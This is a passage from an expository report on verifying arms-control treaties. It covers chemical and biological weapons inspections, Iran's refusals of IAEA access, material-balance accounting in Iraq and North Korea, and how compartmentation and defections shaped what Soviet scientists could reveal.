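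The British trials also showed how easily the two sides could misread each other. When hosts were very helpful, inspectors suspected the hosts were steering them. In one exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had secret orders to gather intelligence, and the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. Both sides were following their own interests, and a newspaper reader could not have told whether the site was innocent.

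In Brazil, some members of a mock inspection team spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what people told them. Even in exercises, American military sites tended to tell inspectors as little as possible in their briefings.

The trials provide better evidence about protecting secrets than about catching violators. The hosts were cooperative governments, and inspecting a host that has no illegal program doesn't test how well inspectors would find one. The teams also had only around ten people, whereas the workshop's hypothetical inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex needed 30.

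### Why no state has requested one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that no country had requested a real challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. No member had invoked the treaty's other emergency procedure, an investigation of alleged use, either.

Members took other routes in the disputes they raised publicly in 2026. In March, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used Article IX to request a formal clarification from Russia, which is a written answer obtained through the Executive Council. Russia replied eight days later. France returned to the matter in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In November, Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russia of using toxic chemicals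 on the battlefield in Ukraine and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible. It also called for a Sudanese national investigation into alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

One explanation for this record is that requesting a challenge inspection is politically risky. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state can respond with a challenge of its own. John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, complained in 2002 that some members portrayed the procedure as an abuse of power. The United States had by then repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. None of these accusations led to a request for an inspection.

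Accusers may also fear that the inspectors will find nothing. A government that requests an inspection must reveal some of its intelligence, and after five days' warning the team may arrive at a clean building. The request may then have falsely accused an innocent state, or given a guilty one an international report with no evidence against it. Tucker's workshop thought inspectors were less likely to find a "smoking gun", which it considered unlikely, than a pattern of discrepancies, which leaves room for argument. It also warned that a badly run first inspection could damage the credibility of the whole system.

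A more favorable explanation is that states settle their doubts privately. Article IX encourages them to consult one another first, whenever possible. Open Nuclear Network (2024), a research organization that studied the chemical and biological treaties for lessons about nuclear testing, found that formal requests for clarification are very public and that governments can build confidence more easily in private. Outsiders cannot count the disputes settled this way, so they cannot tell how much of the record is due to consultation.

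Governments have also found substitutes for challenge inspections. At members' request, the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. Most of the well-known cases concerned chemicals that someone had already used, so investigators had victims and samples to work from. A challenge inspection is designed for the harder case of a hidden plant or stockpile. The special missions may explain why members did not need challenge inspections after an attack, but they do not replace them in the search for undeclared production.

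Syria was the case where critics most wanted governments to request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. The Arms Control Association (2021), an American policy group, urged members to establish a precedent.

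The longer members go without requesting a challenge inspection, the less certain it becomes that the procedure would work. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for the inspection team. The OPCW told its Council that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. The possibility of a challenge may still deter some governments, but the absence of requests does not show this, because there would also be no requests if everyone had stopped taking the threat seriously.

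### The protocol that the United States rejected

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to adopt a similar system. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have set up an inspectorate and required governments to declare certain laboratories and plants. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random, followed up doubtful declarations and investigated suspected violations. In the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text. That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support it even with changes, and the talks broke down.

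Mahley argued that the protocol would do little to expose or deter violators, because visitors to dual-use plants would rarely see anything conclusive and a government could keep a secret program away from declared sites. He said the visits would also put companies' secrets and American biodefense work at risk. Drug companies had been warning about the risk to their secrets since the Russian visit to Pfizer.

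Both complaints can be true, even though one describes visits as too weak and the other as too intrusive. A knowledgeable visitor might pick up a valuable secret from an honest company that had hidden nothing, then learn nothing at a dishonest plant that had spent the week removing evidence.

Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union's governments, argued that it would make cheating riskier and more expensive, because a violator would have to keep a false declaration consistent over many years and inspectors would be entitled to ask about it. They did not expect a single visit to expose a weapons program. On secrecy, they pointed to the managed-access provisions, which left hosts considerable control over what visitors saw. They also pointed out that under the existing arrangement nobody had a right to inspect anything.

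The evidence does more to answer the objection about secrets. The British trials showed ways to admit inspectors to very sensitive buildings, and the US Defense Department had hosted inspectors under the chemical treaty without any leak it knew of. Neither example involved a drug company's laboratory, so the industry's fear had some basis. But rules like those for chemical sampling could have reduced the danger.

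The objection about detection is harder to dismiss, because a violator can use every protection that reassures an honest company. The inspectors who visited Biopreparat found telling signs but could not prove what they meant. Even so, the visits gave their governments more information than they would have had otherwise. The American position was a stronger argument against expecting proof than against having inspections.

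In 2026 the biological weapons treaty still had no inspectorate. Its members have returned to the subject in a working group they created in December 2022. According to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, which carries the American government's statement on the outcome, the group was to recommend measures on compliance, verification, scientific advances, transparency and several other matters. The group can only advise, so even if it agreed on a recommendation, governments would still have to negotiate the powers of any inspectors and the limits on their access, as they did in the 1990s.

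### Parchin and the undeclared locations in Iran

Iran is the best-documented case of a state keeping inspectors out, because the IAEA has reported on its requests and Iran's answers for more than two decades. The longest dispute over a single military site was about Parchin, a large complex southeast of Tehran.

Inspectors visited parts of Parchin in 2005 and found nothing suspicious. The agency later received information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in another building there, for explosives tests that could help design a nuclear weapon. It asked to see that building in early 2012, but Iran refused, arguing among other things that inspectors had already been to the site and that the two sides first had to agree on terms. Over the next three years, satellite images showed workers demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt.

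Iran and the IAEA agreed on a form of managed access in 2015. Iranian technicians took samples inside the building, which was empty, while the agency monitored them, and the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, visited briefly. In its assessment that December, the agency said that the samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also said that its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building was used to store chemicals, and that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined verification. Because Iran had refused access for three years, the original question could not be firmly answered either way.

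A shorter refusal by Iran in 2020 delayed inspectors but did not stop them from finding evidence. In January, the IAEA asked to enter two locations that Iran had never declared. Iran refused until August, after the agency's Board had called on it to comply, and inspectors entered both places by the end of September. Their samples contained uranium particles that had been through industrial processing, although inspectors could not tell from the particles who had done the work or exactly what it was for.

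These findings became part of a long dispute over undeclared material. On June 12, 2025, the Board ruled that Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over several undeclared locations amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran has continued to contest the case. A condensed Persian text of the IAEA's November 13, 2026 report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), describes a letter that the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, sent to Iran that October. Grossi wrote that the recent resolutions concerned possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and that Iran had not yet explained, rather than the matters covered in the 2015 assessment.

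### The loss of continuity after June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board's ruling, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. The IAEA, which had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, suspended its work and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

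The interruption ended the agency's continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of where monitored items are. Inspectors can measure a container of uranium once, seal it, and rely on the seal and on cameras between visits. If bombs destroy the seals, or nobody can check them for many months, inspectors know only what was there before. When they return, they have to find and measure everything again, and if something is missing, they have to work out whether an explosion scattered it or someone moved it.

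Several attempts to restore access failed. In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a framework for inspections, but Iran declared it void on November 20, the day the Board passed another resolution. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unworkable and practically impossible. That month the agency also reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The agency asked to check the contents, and Iran refused. New American and Israeli strikes began on February 28.

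In June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran's enriched uranium would be diluted on site with the IAEA watching. On July 8, President Trump announced that the memorandum was over. In September, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

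By the November report, the agency had gone more than a year without continuity of knowledge over Iran's highly enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency could not confirm the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The highly enriched uranium is at 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent usual in weapons.

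The agency was also worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025. Inspectors had planned their first visit for June 13, the day the bombing started. Without access, they could verify very little about the declared site. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

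Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant in September and October 2026, where they carried out routine checks, counted the nuclear material and prepared for the transfer of spent fuel to a new store. But the agency reported that it had no access to any other facility it had asked to inspect. Grossi proposed that inspectors return gradually and offered to take Iran's safety concerns into account. Iran answered in a letter of November 3 that American threats against its nuclear sites had removed the conditions for normal inspection.

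### What a refusal proves

A state can breach a treaty by refusing inspectors access, even if the refusal doesn't show that it has a weapons program. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to let the IAEA verify its nuclear material, and Article 19 applies when the agency cannot verify that none has gone to weapons. When the agency's Board relied on that article in June 2026, it did not have to show that Iran was building a bomb. If such proof were required, a state could avoid any consequence by denying inspectors the evidence they would need.

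Iran argues that war has made its obligations impossible to carry out, so it is not in breach. It has some practical grounds for concern. Military attacks followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and in November 2026 Iran objected to an American offer of $20 million for information on its nuclear work, saying the offer could encourage inspectors to spy. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but not that they ended Iran's obligations. In principle, governments can settle that legal question without knowing what is in the tunnels.

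How strongly a refusal suggests a hidden program depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that in peacetime 90 percent of violators would turn inspectors away from a particular site, and 30 percent of innocent states would do the same to protect other secrets. A refusal then multiplies the odds of a violation by three. If the site has been bombed and the owner expects another attack, perhaps 80 percent of innocent states would refuse. A refusal would then be very weak evidence, multiplying the odds by only about 1.1.

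Innocent hosts sometimes refuse access. Pfizer resisted a visit by Russian inspectors, but that was little evidence of whether it made weapons. Inspectors can often learn more from what else a host does when it refuses. Iran was changing the Parchin site while it kept inspectors away, which an owner with nothing to hide has less reason to do. If a host offers other evidence, such as samples or a partial view, inspectors can test it. Rejecting every alternative makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, unless the host can point to a danger that the alternatives would also pose.

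Iran's refusal in late 2026 has several possible explanations because it covers so many places and the threat of attack is so real. Tabnak notes that the November report does not by itself prove that Iran diverted material to weapons. In June, Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, where it was before the strikes. Iran may have left it there because moving it was too dangerous, or it may have taken some of it elsewhere. Inspectors cannot tell which until they can go in and measure it.

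## What can records and material accounts prove?

Inspectors had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium by 2026, but they knew from the IAEA's accounts how much to look for. The method behind such accounts is the material balance, a comparison of what entered a program with what its owner used, shipped and kept. For one plant over one period, the calculation is:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

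A storage site that begins the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 50 and ships 60 should end it with 90. If inspectors find only 85, they know that 5 kilograms are unaccounted for, but not why. The owner may have sent the material to a secret workshop, it may be stuck inside pipes, or it may never have existed because somebody misread a scale when a delivery came in.

### Measurement error

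Each term in the equation is a measurement, so the result carries the errors of all four. This matters most at plants that handle a great deal of a material when a weapon needs very little of it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, may handle 8,000 kilograms a year. With a measurement error of 1 percent, the uncertainty is:

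8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

Eighty kilograms is ten times the amount needed for a bomb. Even a plant with no theft would often show a gap of tens of kilograms, or an apparent surplus, so inspectors have to decide how big a gap should raise an alarm. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation (a measure of spread), and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of annual balances, they have to set the alarm at about 132 kilograms (1.645 × 80). A theft of exactly that much would go undetected half the time. A loss would have to reach about 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs, to set off the alarm 95 percent of the time.

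Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by closing the account more often. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kilograms, and 1 percent of that is less than 7 kilograms. But an instrument that reads slightly low in January will probably read low in February too, and these errors add up over the year instead of canceling out. This is one reason the IAEA also uses cameras and seals at such plants. A camera on the only exit may catch a theft far too small to show in the accounts.

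### Iraq's growth media

Inspectors in Iraq had much cruder figures, but the gap they found was too large to be a measurement error. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and oversee their destruction. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear program. Iraq told UNSCOM that its biological work had been basic military research by ten people at a single site, Salman Pak.

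UNSCOM's biologists became interested in growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections. According to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM reviewed all its information in autumn 1994 and tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. In December it asked several governments what they knew about sales. The Jewish news agency JTA reported that Israel supplied copies of papers documenting the British company Oxoid's sale of 10 tons. Smithson puts Iraq's purchase from Oxoid at 40 tons, so the Israeli papers may have covered only part of it.

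UNSCOM published its own figures in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of April 10. A state import office had bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media in 1988, and Iraq said the purchase was for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own declarations, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted a very long time:

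39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg per year = 195 years

The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four to five years, so the hospitals could have used about 1,000 kilograms at most before the guarantee ran out.

Inspectors found some 22 tons still in storage. If the opening stock is taken as zero and only documented use is subtracted, the balance in tons is:

0 + 39 − 0 − 22 = 17

Even if the hospitals had met all their needs from this shipment for seven years, they would have used less than 1.4 tons, and more than 15 tons would still have been missing.

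The packaging was wrong for hospitals too. Growth media spoil soon after opening, so diagnostic laboratories normally buy packages of a kilogram or less. This order came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It also left out the types of media that hospitals use most.

When UNSCOM pressed Iraq on these points, Iraq called the order a one-time mistake. UNSCOM then pointed to further purchases in 1989 and 1990. It had also learned that the health ministry had kept buying small packages through its own import office. Some contained the same two media that the other office had bought by the ton months before, which made little sense if both offices were supplying the same hospitals.

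Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tons of media to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. On this account, Iraq had sent none to hospitals in regions without riots, such as Baghdad. It also had not sent the looted hospitals any replacements, although it had tons of the same media in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show that a health ministry store had received the shipment, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

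Other purchases fit the same pattern. Iraq acknowledged buying four filling machines only after UNSCOM showed it the evidence. It said that bombing had destroyed them at Salman Pak, but it had earlier said that it moved all the equipment out before the bombing and lost none. Iraq flatly denied trying to order particular strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed the order. Al Hakam, a desert plant that Iraq described as an animal-feed factory, had a fermenter whose purchase certificate named a different destination.

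UNSCOM concluded in April there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of these goods to produce biological warfare agents. It could not tell from the missing media how much agent Iraq had made or whether any was in weapons. But it had disproved Iraq's story using sales records and Iraq's own figures for hospital use, before any senior insider talked.

### Admissions, a defection and a chicken house

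A second UN Security Council *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated June 20, reported that other governments had since supplied more documents supporting UNSCOM's conclusion. Iraq still refused to discuss the subject, and at the end of May its officials had declined even to meet the biologists who came to Baghdad with UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus.

A third UN Security Council *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated October 11, reports that on July 1 Iraqi officials told Ekeus in a brief oral presentation that Iraq had run an offensive biological program and produced agents. Both then and in a written declaration on August 4, Iraq denied putting any into weapons. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and media use to make the missing tons appear explained.

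Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan on August 7. He had run Iraq's banned weapons programs for long periods. Iraq quickly invited Ekeus back and told him that Kamel had hidden information from inspectors without the leadership's knowledge. On August 17, Iraq admitted that before the Gulf War it had filled 25 missile warheads and 166 bombs, a number it later changed to 157, with biological agents.

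On August 20, before leaving, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had not given him a single document to support its new account. An Iraqi general then asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm, which the general said had belonged to Kamel. The team found boxes in a locked chicken house there containing well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and weapons components. Most of the papers were about the nuclear program. UNSCOM doubted that the collection was complete, because it contained no defense ministry archives and no papers from the headquarters of the corporation that ran Iraq's weapons industry.

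Kamel defected five weeks after Iraq admitted production, so he cannot have prompted that admission. His defection does appear to have prompted Iraq's later admission about weapons, which it had still been denying three days before he left.

The missing media were only part of the reason for the July admission, however. Because of them, UNSCOM would not accept an answer that left out production, but Iraq also wanted to escape economic sanctions. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, had told Ekeus that Iraq would address the biological issue if it saw a prospect of relief. On June 30 he said that UNSCOM's latest report was positive enough for Iraq to go ahead. *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995), a report on the Security Council's July 11 review, suggests that the admission then delayed any relief.

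### What the accounts had missed

UNSCOM had been much more satisfied with Iraq's account of its chemical weapons and missiles. In June 1995 it was confident that it had a good overall picture of the chemical program and had essentially finished accounting for the missiles. The documents from the farm and Iraq's new admissions overturned both judgments within three months.

According to the UN Security Council's October note, Iraq worked on the nerve agent VX from at least May 1985 to December 1990 and reached an industrial scale. Iraq had said that it made VX only on a laboratory scale, between April 1987 and September 1988. The documents also showed at least $100 million in undeclared purchases by Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment. Some munitions that Iraq had counted as chemical turned out to be biological, so the chemical account no longer balanced.

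Physical evidence had supported part of the false account. In the spring of 1995, Iraq had told inspectors where it had buried an ingredient of VX. Inspectors took samples from the pits, found the chemical, and judged the size of the pits roughly consistent with the amount declared. This evidence confirmed that Iraq had disposed of some of the chemical, but not when its VX program began or how much VX it had made.

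Iraq also falsified its missile account. It declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but the true number was 83. UNSCOM thought Iraq had added the other six to cover undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. A material account can therefore balance because someone falsified an entry to make it balance.

UNSCOM acknowledged in its final report that it had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value when it made its early positive findings (annex to Türk and van Walsum 1999, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*). After August 1995 it put more effort into finding documents and physical remains.

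The result was a much better account of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| War with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Tests, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some tests |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for nearly all firings |
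| Destruction under UNSCOM supervision, 1991 | 48 | Inspectors' own observation |
| Secret destruction by Iraq, 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; engine remains from 83 |
| Total | 819 | |

The foreign supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery figures and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. Inspectors dug up the remains of missiles that Iraq had destroyed and identified 83 of the 85 engines. In November 1997 the members of UNSCOM said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles were "effectively accounted for". The accounting still relied partly on trust, because its largest entry, for the war with Iran, was based on Iraqi documents that other sources only partly confirmed. It also left out seven missiles that Iraq said it had made itself and then destroyed, of which inspectors found no remains.

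Material accounting works well for missiles because they are large, can be counted individually and leave wreckage. But bacteria multiply, so nobody can infer the final quantity of an agent from the amount of seed culture. UNSCOM never established a material balance for the biological program, and wrote in 1999 that it had no firm basis for either side of the balance.

An account can also fail because it omits a source of supply. Smithson reports that Iraq had trouble importing growth media in 1990 and then developed the ability to make its own from local ingredients. Inspectors who tracked only imports would have missed any growth media Iraq made itself.

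A single document can cast doubt on a long-standing account. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document listing the chemical munitions that Iraq had used in the 1980s. It listed about 6,000 fewer aerial bombs than Iraq had declared using. If the document was right, Iraq might have had 6,000 more bombs in 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed in its opening stock. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it, despite demands from the Security Council. When inspections resumed in November 2002, UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, used gaps like this one as a starting point.

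### The nuclear documents of September 1991

Inspectors had obtained revealing papers once before, without an Iraqi general to guide them. In September 1991, an IAEA team led by the American David Kay searched two buildings in Baghdad where Iraq's secret nuclear organization had offices. At the first building, Iraqi officials took the documents from the inspectors and later returned only some of them. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand over what they had collected, and the Iraqis held the team in the parking lot for four days.

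By then Iraq had admitted enriching uranium but insisted that the purpose was peaceful. The papers included a progress report from the first half of 1990 on the design of an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a nuclear core. The IAEA learned from the report that Al Atheer, which Iraq had presented as a center for materials research, was a main site for the weapons work. Other papers dealt with staff and purchases.

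A material balance could not have shown any of this, because the quantity of uranium does not reveal how its owner plans to use it. The report was strong evidence of purpose because Iraqi officials had written it for colleagues who already knew the secret and did not need a cover story.

The documents still left out an important part of the program. The IAEA learned only after Kamel's defection that Iraq had begun a crash effort in 1990, after invading Kuwait, to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. That fuel was under safeguards, and inspectors accounted for it accurately after the war, but their accounting did not show that Iraq had been preparing to break the rules.

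### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration under a new safeguards agreement. The government said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear center, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors checked this account against the material itself by sampling the plutonium and the waste and wiping surfaces in the laboratory to collect stray particles.

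Plutonium from a reactor carries a kind of clock. It contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium-241, in a little over 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. If *t* is the number of years since separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately:

e^(0.0485*t*) − 1

After plutonium is separated, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 rises to about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. Plutonium from a single separation should give a single date, but the North Korean samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different composition from the plutonium North Korea had presented, so at least some of the waste must have come from another batch.

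These findings were strong evidence that the declaration was false, because they relied on how fast plutonium decays, which North Korea could not change even if it rewrote its operating records.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. A particle has the same age and composition whether it comes from a batch of a few grams or several kilograms, so the undeclared amount could have been trivial or enough for a bomb. American intelligence analysts thought there might be enough for one or two bombs, but they based this largely on how long the reactor had been shut down in 1989 and how much fuel North Korea could have removed in that time.

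The IAEA hoped to narrow the range by examining two sites that it believed held nuclear waste, but North Korea refused access to them in 1993. Measurements of selected fuel rods from the reactor could also have provided evidence by showing how long the rods had been inside. In 1994, however, North Korea unloaded the fuel without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed. After that, the IAEA could no longer work out the correct account, although it had proved that North Korea's was wrong.

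### How records fail

Forgery is the most obvious problem. Iraq's "recreated" delivery papers and false fermenter certificate were meant to deceive outsiders. But records can also be false for reasons unrelated to weapons. Smithson describes how Soviet workers falsified production figures because the five-year plans set unrealistic targets. If an inspector had found an impossible production log at a Soviet factory, a manager might have falsified it only to protect his job.

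A government may also claim to have destroyed its records. Iraq said it had ordered the destruction of all documents on its banned programs in 1991. UNSCOM did not believe a state would throw away the results of research that had cost billions of dollars. After the discovery at the farm, Iraqi officials admitted that a "high authority" had told the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important papers for the security services.

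Sometimes nobody makes a record. The security services reportedly collected those papers without written orders and gave no receipts. Iraq also said that the order to destroy its biological weapons was oral, and no Iraqi official could recall the exact date. Such a story may be true, even though it is convenient for a government with something to hide. A state that destroys illegal weapons in secret has good reason to avoid paperwork, although it may later need that paperwork to prove that the weapons are gone.

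The hardest records to challenge are accurate ones about a cover activity. According to Smithson, Al Hakam made roughly 40 tons of biopesticide a year from 1992 until its destruction in 1996. Saddam Hussein had approved this work in 1991 as a cover story for a plant built to make weapons agents. An inspector could have checked the entire biopesticide log against the warehouse stock and found no errors. To learn what the plant was for, the inspector would have had to ask why its owners had built it so secretly, and why an animal-feed factory had expensive air filters suited to work with infectious material.

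Inspectors can test a record by asking who wrote it, when, and for whom. The nuclear progress report of 1990 was more believable than the hospital delivery papers because its writers did not expect a foreigner to read it. Inspectors can also look for a pattern in what is missing. Accidents usually destroy papers more or less at random, but nearly all the omissions in Iraq's draft biological declaration of July 1995 concerned weapons or links to the military. A record is also more credible if it contains details that inspectors can check elsewhere, such as serial numbers, because a forger who invents a number risks someone else having the real one.

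### Which records are hardest to falsify together

An independent record is one the inspected party neither wrote nor controls. The best come from people who had their own reasons to keep accurate accounts at the time.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's orders and shipping papers | What the buyer ordered, how much, and when it left | The supplier may have broken the law too |
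| Export licenses and customs entries | Goods crossing a border, and their stated use | The stated use and destination may be false |
| Bank payments | Who paid whom, how much and when | Cash and front companies can hide the buyer |
| Electricity and water bills | How heavily a site operated | They do not show what the work was for |

Iraq's weapons programs left many records, such as invoices, with foreign suppliers. Iraq could destroy its own copies but had no control over the suppliers' copies. UNMOVIC (2005) established that more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided critical technology, equipment and materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs between the mid-1970s and 1990.

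Getting the foreign copies was slow. In 1999, eight years after it started work, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about purchases. Iraq had also bought goods through middlemen and front companies, and Smithson reports that it paid one small German firm with a suitcase of cash.

Export licenses also have limits, even in a country that keeps good records, because they are of little use to an inspector if searching them costs too much. In March 1998, a British minister told Parliament that Britain had issued eight licenses for growth media to Iraq since May 1997 (Hansard 1998). The government had confirmed that each was for medical supplies and had notified the UN's sanctions committee. In another answer that month, the government identified 30 such licenses between August 1990 and September 1996, but said that checking whether officials had issued a certain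 broader type of license in the early 1990s would cost too much (Hansard 1998).

The hardest records to fake together are probably a foreign supplier's shipping papers, the exporting country's customs entry and the bank payment for the same goods. To falsify all three, a government would need help from a company, a customs service and a bank, probably in more than one country. Each would also have to alter other entries in its own books so that the supplier's stock, the customs totals and the bank's balances still added up. If inspectors then find the goods and read the serial number, the forged records have to match that too. Agreement among several documents means much less if they all rely on what the buyer told the seller. For example, a false end-use statement can be copied from the order to the license and then to the customs form, so that all three agree.

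UNSCOM and the IAEA tried to build this kind of cross-check into future trade. They proposed that Iraq fill out a notification form for dual-use imports and that other countries' sales to Iraq be monitored. Inspectors could then look for the goods at the declared destination, at border crossings or anywhere else in Iraq where they had reason to think the goods might be.

Utility records are most useful for checking how intensively a known site worked. A power company has to generate the electricity it sells, so hiding a very large customer would leave a gap in its accounts. This check is weak against a government hiding its own program, because the government may own the power company and can order it to change the bills, just as it controls its customs service. The check is stronger against a private company hiding something from its government. Electricity use could also support compute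 accounting, which checks that the declared uses of an AI data center add up to the computation its chips could have done.

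## What can workers reveal, and what keeps them silent?

Shipping papers and electricity bills rarely show what a plant was for. Its workers may know, but many people in weapons programs never learn the purpose of their work, and those who do can face prison or execution for telling an inspector.

### Clearance levels in the Soviet program

Governments protect secret programs through compartmentation, dividing the work so that each person knows only part of it. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of clearance in the biological program. Scientists signed a secrecy pledge at every level.

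| Level | What managers told the scientist | What the scientist could truthfully tell an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A research topic, such as how a bacterium causes disease | The topic, which laboratories were off limits, and which buildings had unusual security |
| 2 | The work was for defense against an American weapons program | That the purpose was defensive |
| 3 | The work was offensive, with an overview of selected projects | That a weapons program existed, and some of its projects |
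| 4 | Details of particular weapons and some of the links between them | Which weapons, and who else worked on them |

Even in a private interview, with no minder and no threats, a second-level scientist could have told an inspector something false and believed it. The answer would also have matched Biopreparat's "closed legend" of defensive research.

Many scientists guessed more than their managers told them. Recruits thought it odd that they could not discuss their work with the laboratory next door. Smithson reports that one scientist vomited within minutes of a second-level briefing, so the defense story cannot have reassured everyone. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only a baby could have failed to see what the work was for. But a first-level scientist who suspected weapons work could have pointed out the guarded building without being able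 to say what was in it.

Very few workers could have told an inspector more. The CISSM slides, which list three levels of awareness instead of four, report that only 30 of the 4,200 staff at the Koltsovo institute had the clearance to know that the work was offensive. An inspector who picked ten employees at random would have had about a 7 percent chance of meeting at least one of the 30.

Compartmentation also kept information from politicians. According to the slides, only four men at the top of the Soviet state knew everything, and even the memorandum Gorbachev received about the program in 1990 contained some disinformation. Yeltsin later complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies. A minister's sincere denial may therefore be no better evidence than a technician's. Some officials outside the program, however, knew the denials were false. When a Biopreparat manager brought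 the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to the American and British protest of May 1990, the deputy minister said he knew none of it was true.

Some scientists may not have known they were breaking a treaty. Those at the military institutes heard about the Biological Weapons Convention from their superiors, who added that the Americans were cheating. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the convention. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that it had entered into force but did not print the articles containing the ban.

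Scientists who objected had nowhere to take their objections. They lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, the KGB spied on them constantly, and censors reviewed everything the press published. Only a few trusted scientists could travel abroad. The program also paid its scientists well and gave them access to special shops, so those who spoke out risked losing these comforts as well as being punished.

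### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik was the first senior Biopreparat insider to defect, in October 1989. He had directed its Leningrad institute, so he knew the projects there in detail, and he also knew several of the other institutes well. British officials debriefed him for months. He described a large weapons program behind the civilian front, and his account overturned a belief in London and Washington that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

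As Kelly wrote for VERTIC, the American and British visits confirmed Pasechnik's descriptions of the places they covered. A second check came in 1992, when another defector from Pasechnik's institute reported that violations were continuing.

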